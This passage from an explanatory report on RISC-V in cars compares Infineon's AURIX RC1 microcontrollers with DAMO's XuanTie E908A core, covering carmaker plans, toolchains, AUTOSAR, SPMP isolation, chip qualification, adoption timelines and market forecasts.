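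Infineon offers a virtual prototype, a program that imitates the RC1 on an ordinary computer, so customers can start writing software before they have a chip. Wang Liwen, another Infineon vice president, said customers can apply for it online and try the software package free for up to six months, according to Gasgoo's *RISC-V enters vehicles, automakers begin drawing up timelines* (2026).

Synopsys, which supplies the prototype, says engineers can complete up to 90% of their software validation before the physical system is available. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Advances Virtual Development of Next-Generation Automotive and Physical AI Applications* does not explain how Synopsys arrived at that figure. Fast virtual models usually imitate what a chip does without reproducing the exact time each step takes. Engineers could use such a model to find that a program sends the wrong brake command,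 but they would still need the real chip to show that the right command always arrives on time.

A chipmaker that licenses the E908A would have to assemble much of this package itself:

| | Infineon AURIX RC1 | XuanTie E908A |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Finished microcontrollers | A core design for a chipmaker to build into a chip |
| Memory and network connections | Included | Chosen by the chipmaker |
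| Safety grade | Designed for uses up to ASIL-D | ASIL-B and ASIL-D, according to DAMO |
| Car software | Packages from Infineon and its partners | None announced |
| First samples | First half of 2027 | No chip announced |

Infineon also expects to make the RC1 for more than a decade, Liu reported from an interview with the company. Carmakers need such a commitment because they build a model for years and then have to supply spare parts. For the E908A, the chipmaker would have to make that commitment, and it would depend on DAMO to keep supporting the core.

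A Chinese chipmaker could license the core to build a smaller, cheaper chip for one job, or to build a safety island inside a self-driving chip, which a separate microcontroller cannot replace exactly. A carmaker that designs its own chips can also license a core directly.

### What the carmakers promised

At the Shanghai event, Infineon and the China EV100 Research Institute, an industry research group, also launched the RISC-V Club to connect carmakers with chip and software companies. More than a hundred guests attended. The partial guest list in 电子产品世界's *英飞凌AURIX RC1产品现场发布暨RISC-V Club成立仪式成功举办* (2026) includes three competing core designers, Andes, Nuclei and MIPS, but not DAMO.

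Four carmakers described their plans, which Sina's *RISC-V上车，车企开始排时间表* (2026) covers in the most detail:

| Carmaker | Stated plan | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chery | Be among the first to mass-produce cars with the RC1, and write common interface specifications with Infineon | Stages in 2027, 2029 and 2030, but no date for the first car |
| Leapmotor | Use RISC-V products in its new generation of cars | "Soon" |
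| Geely | Start with a clearly defined control function and compare the result with its existing chips | None |
| Xiaomi | Study communication, small AI programs and software isolation with Infineon | None |

Chery has made the firmest commitment. Its executive vice president, Qi Shilong, offered to test RISC-V in body electronics, thermal management and powertrain, and to share what Chery learns from building more than 2 million vehicles a year. Chery's plan gives years for joint work on compilers, debugging, operating systems and certification, but not for when customers could buy a car with the chip.

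Leapmotor still uses mostly Arm and proprietary designs in its microcontrollers. Xiaomi has more experience with RISC-V, because its openvela operating system supports the instruction set and runs on more than 10 million household and other connected devices. But its existing car work with Infineon includes software for the TC4 series, which uses TriCore. Xiaomi did not name a car that would use RISC-V.

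Zhang Yongwei, who heads the China EV100 Research Institute, expects some kinds of RISC-V chip to reach cars in large numbers within one or two years. That is possible for chips suppliers are already testing, but would leave the RC1 very little time after its first samples.

### Why carmakers want RISC-V

Qi's main argument was that carmakers could reuse low-level software, the code that connects a car's functions to a particular chip. He said changing the chip used to mean redoing all of this code. With a common instruction set, he expects changing the chip to be more like a configuration upgrade.

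This is only partly true of the instruction set by itself. A carmaker that moved a window controller from an RC1 to a chip with an E908A could keep the same compiler and much of the operating system. But RISC-V does not define how a program starts a motor or sends a message on the car's network, because those circuits lie outside the core. If the two chips use different registers for the motor, an engineer has to rewrite and retest the motor's driver software. Chery's planned interface specifications are therefore at least as important to its argument as RISC-V.

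Chery also wants at least two or three suppliers for each important part of the chain, so that it does not replace one dependence with another. Qi mentioned rising chip prices and said that traditional car chips take too long to develop. If its software ran on several companies' chips, Chery could switch when one company raised prices or ran short. DAMO's customers could then become a second source, provided that their chips follow the same interfaces as Infineon's. DAMO does not seem to have joined Quintauris, the company behind the RT-Europa specification.

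Ding Ke, a senior chip engineer at the state-owned carmaker Changan, said the company's ultimate goal was instead to lower processor prices, and that it wanted to manage its chips down to the level of the licensed core. According to Gasgoo's *Changan Auto's Ding Ke* (2026), Changan is also exploring its own RISC-V instructions for AI calculations. This would make it a more natural customer for DAMO than a carmaker that buys finished chips.

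Changan's wish to customize conflicts with Chery's wish to reuse software. A program that relies on Changan's private instructions will not run on another company's core unless engineers also write a version without them. Changan could limit this extra work by using its private instructions only in a few AI routines.

Tests of RISC-V's speed have also given different results. Ding said Changan's 2022 evaluation found that RISC-V microcontrollers had overtaken Arm in computing power, with similar real-time performance. A five-stage RISC-V core could begin handling an interrupt within 120 clock cycles, or 0.4 microseconds at 300 megahertz. But United Automotive Electronic Systems (UAES), a large parts supplier, told the Shanghai meeting that its RISC-V cores still scored below Arm's Cortex-M7. Neither company named the RISC-V cores, and Changan may have compared its core with a slower Arm design.

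UAES considers raw speed a secondary problem. Ding Feng, who develops its controller technology, said the real differences were in the chip's internal connections, memory, interrupts and compiler. Most of these depend on the chipmaker, so DAMO's claimed 20% lead for the E908A would not guarantee a faster controller.

### China's push for its own car chips

RISC-V also gives China's government and industry a way to depend less on foreign technology. Zhang said the new five-year plans for the electronics and car industries explicitly include RISC-V. Sina quotes no text or target from the plans, so his remark is evidence of official support but not of any quota or funding.

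Local officials and industry groups stated the aim more explicitly at the August conference in Suzhou. Li Jie, an official of the city's high-tech zone, said RISC-V could break the long dominance of x86 and Arm. Zheng Jiang, who chairs Jiangsu province's RISC-V industry alliance, said Chinese suppliers still made only a small share of car chips and called RISC-V the main route to replacing foreign chips, 集微 reported.

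Xia Xianzhao, chief expert at CATARC, a state-owned car research and testing organization, considered control of the technology more important than flexibility and said China's car industry was investing in RISC-V primarily to secure its survival. He said work on an industry standard for RISC-V in cars formally began in 2026. The industry ministry, the market regulator and the body that oversees state-owned companies support a separate alliance for testing and certifying car chips.

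Infineon is taking part in both efforts. Xia said it was the only chip company leading work in the standards group and the first foreign company the alliance had invited to join. A carmaker that buys the RC1 still depends on a foreign chip supplier, but the RISC-V software it develops would make a later move to a Chinese chip easier. The RC1 could take early orders away from DAMO's customers but also make it easier for them to sell chips to carmakers later.

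### Compilers, debuggers and AUTOSAR

Wei Hao, who leads intelligent hardware work at Geely's research institute, listed software first among his concerns. He wanted to know how many existing drivers and programs Geely could reuse and whether the tools were mature enough.

A compiler turns engineers' code into a processor's instructions. If it makes a mistake, correct code for a brake controller can become a faulty program, and engineers will not find the error by reading their code. ISO 26262 therefore requires them to justify their trust in such tools. They can do this by using a tool that the supplier has qualified, as long as they use the version and settings the qualification covers.

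In Suzhou, the German company HighTec presented C, C++ and Rust compilers for RISC-V that meet ASIL-D requirements, according to 集微. TASKING, which makes compilers and debuggers, announced support for the RC1 in *TASKING's Unified Toolchain Supports Infineon's New AURIX RC1 RISC-V-based Automotive MCU Family* (2026). But Cai Jingyang, who leads the computing unit at the parts supplier Luxshare, said that the quality of compilers, debuggers and simulators still varied, and that certification and long-term support were incomplete.

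Cai described a circular problem in which carmakers wait for good tools before they choose a chip, toolmakers wait for a wider range of software and partners, and those partners wait until enough cars use the chips. A large supplier such as Infineon can break this cycle by promising toolmakers sales. DAMO could benefit too, because a compiler for the RC1 already handles the standard RISC-V instructions that the RC1 shares with DAMO's design.

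The next layer is AUTOSAR, a common structure for car software. It separates programs such as window control from the drivers for a specific chip. When the window program sends a message, a driver writes it into the registers of that chip's network circuit. The chipmaker or a software partner has to supply these drivers for every new chip. DAMO can't write them in advance, because its customers choose the network circuits.

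ETAS, a software company owned by Bosch, has released an AUTOSAR system for C*Core's CCRC4 that runs six cores in parallel. China's Neusoft Reach has adapted its AUTOSAR software for the RC1 using the virtual prototype and plans to release a development kit with the first samples in 2027.

UAES has some of the best evidence that the layers can work together. It has one domain controller product running and has worked with two RISC-V core designs, three operating systems and three sets of tools. Its tests go beyond a basic demonstration, with network messages, diagnostics and the watchdog all working. UAES did not say whether the software has passed a safety assessment.

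### Isolation and optional extensions

A carmaker that combines functions on one chip also has to keep each function's software separate. Cai said that transferring functions from several small control units to a zone controller moves the complexity into one chip rather than removing it.

The newly approved SPMP extension helps with this. RISC-V processors can run software at different privilege levels, with the most trusted code at the machine level, an operating system at the supervisor level and ordinary programs at the user level. An older protection system lets machine-level code decide which memory areas the other levels may use. SPMP gives the operating system its own rules, so it can change the permitted areas without calling machine-level code each time it switches programs.

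Suppose a chip runs a seat program and a steering program. Before the seat program starts, the operating system gives it access to its own data and the seat motor's registers. If a bug makes the seat program try to write to the steering program's data, the core blocks the write and alerts the operating system.

Linux computers usually do this with virtual memory, in which the processor looks up every address in a table to translate it. A lookup sometimes has to wait for main memory, which makes response times less predictable. SPMP checks the address against a small set of rules inside the core, so it suits real-time work better. SPMP cannot stop the seat program from using too much of the shared memory's bandwidth, and it cannot restrict circuits that copy data without going through the core.

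DAMO has not said whether the E908A supports the SPMP extension. 21世纪经济报道 reported that SPMP's approval was announced at the same summit as the E908A's launch, so DAMO would have had to design the extension into the core before it was final, or add it in a later release.

SPMP also shows how RISC-V's options divide the market. XuanTie's E907 has three optional sets of instructions, one of which requires another, so a chipmaker can order six versions of the same core. A program that uses the optional instructions for fractions will fail on a version without them unless software imitates them. On versions that have them, the operating system also has to save extra registers when it switches programs. Cai said such differences make it hard to use the same compiled programs and drivers on different chips.

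Meng regards this fragmentation as a phase and believes the industry can make the architecture more uniform, according to 网易. He proposed doing this through stable hardware, compatible software, open cooperation and products good enough to compete in particular markets.

He Ning, ESWIN's technology chief, said the barrier in cars is less the chip itself than the whole system, including certification, the supply chain and the long process by which a carmaker adopts a part. Meng's solution would not remove that barrier, because a carmaker would still have to test each chip and approve its supplier even if every RISC-V core had the same features. A common design would mainly save work when the carmaker approved a second chip.

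### Supplier approval

Wei's other two questions concerned this process. One was how a supplier would prove safety, including how the chip detects faults and who takes responsibility for them. The other was what adoption would cost Geely, including testing, tools and maintenance. He advised carmakers to decide before a project starts who will maintain each piece of software and who will respond when something fails.

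To count as car-grade, a chip usually has to pass a set of physical tests called AEC-Q100. In the main life test, the supplier typically runs 77 chips from each of three production batches for 1,000 hours at high temperature, and none may fail. If all 231 pass, the supplier can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.3% of chips would fail under those conditions, so the test can't rule out rare defects. UAES said it adds tests that are twice as strict.

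A thousand hours is about six weeks, so this test explains little of the delay. The carmaker must also test the chip in a control unit and the unit in a vehicle, often in both winter and summer. A problem at any point can force a redesign, after which the supplier has to repeat many of the tests. New suppliers also lack the years of failure records that established suppliers can show from earlier chips.

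### From a license to a car

Infineon's schedule gives a rough idea of how long a chip with the E908A might take to go from announcement to samples. Infineon (2025) announced its RISC-V family in March 2025, and Infineon (2026) added a software package for the virtual prototype a year later. If samples arrive in the first half of 2027 as planned, that will be 22 to 27 months after the announcement.

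The following path assumes that a chipmaker licensed the E908A in December 2026:

| Step | Basis for the estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First samples | Infineon's 22 to 27 months | October 2028 to March 2029 |
| Safety certification, in parallel | Li's three to five years | December 2029 to December 2031 |
| Tools, interfaces and tests with a carmaker | Chery's later stages, about two to three years after the RC1's samples | October 2030 to March 2032 |

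On these assumptions, a car with the E908A in a safety-related function would go into production between late 2030 and early 2032. The last step of this estimate is the weakest, because Chery's stages in 2029 and 2030 are not production dates. Infineon had also begun work before March 2025, so its interval leaves out part of the time needed to design a chip.

A customer could be faster if it licensed the core before the launch without announcing it, or if it already has a certified development process. It could also skip the safety certification by starting with a function that needs no ASIL, such as interior lighting. But the estimate is consistent with XuanTie's history. Computers with the C910 first reached customers four years after that core's launch, and four years from the E908A's launch would be October 2030.

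### Forecasts for RISC-V

The market forecasts that companies quoted in autumn 2026 all show rapid growth, but they measure different things:

| Forecast | What it covers | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia, as reported by 网易 | Worldwide RISC-V shipments | Nearly 50% a year, to a 25% share of chips in 2030 |
| Omdia, as reported by 凤凰网科技 and 钛媒体 | Worldwide RISC-V shipments | Nearly 30% a year, to a share of about 25% of processors in 2030 |
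| RISC-V International's chief executive, Andrea Gallo | All major markets | From 2.5% in 2021 to 33.7% in 2031 |
| Frost & Sullivan | Sales in China of chips with RISC-V as the main processor | From 37.7 billion yuan in 2025 to 219.4 billion in 2030 |

Both versions of Omdia's growth rate appeared in coverage of Meng's talk on October 19. 凤凰网科技 and 钛媒体 give the lower figure. 网易 gives the higher one, which matches Omdia's 2024 forecast of nearly 50% annual growth up to 2030. The lower figure could be a mistake or come from a later edition. If shipments grew faster than expected in 2024 and 2025, they would need to grow less afterward to reach the same share.

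The difference affects estimates of RISC-V's current share. If the total number of processors stayed constant, a 25% share in 2030 would imply a 2026 share of about 5% with 50% annual growth, or almost 9% with 30%. Gallo's forecast is closer to the second case, since steady growth from 2.5% in 2021 to 33.7% in 2031 would put the share at about 9% in 2026.

Frost & Sullivan's figures imply growth of 42% a year, but they measure the market in money and cover only China. Higher sales of expensive server chips could produce much of that growth without any change in cars.

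None of these four forecasts gives a figure for cars. Shu Chuncheng, who runs Leapmotor's supply chain, quoted an industry estimate that RISC-V would cover more than 10% of the market by 2027, but Sina does not specify which market. A 25% share of all processors could come mostly from cheap chips in household devices, where XuanTie already sells well and customers do not need years of safety tests.
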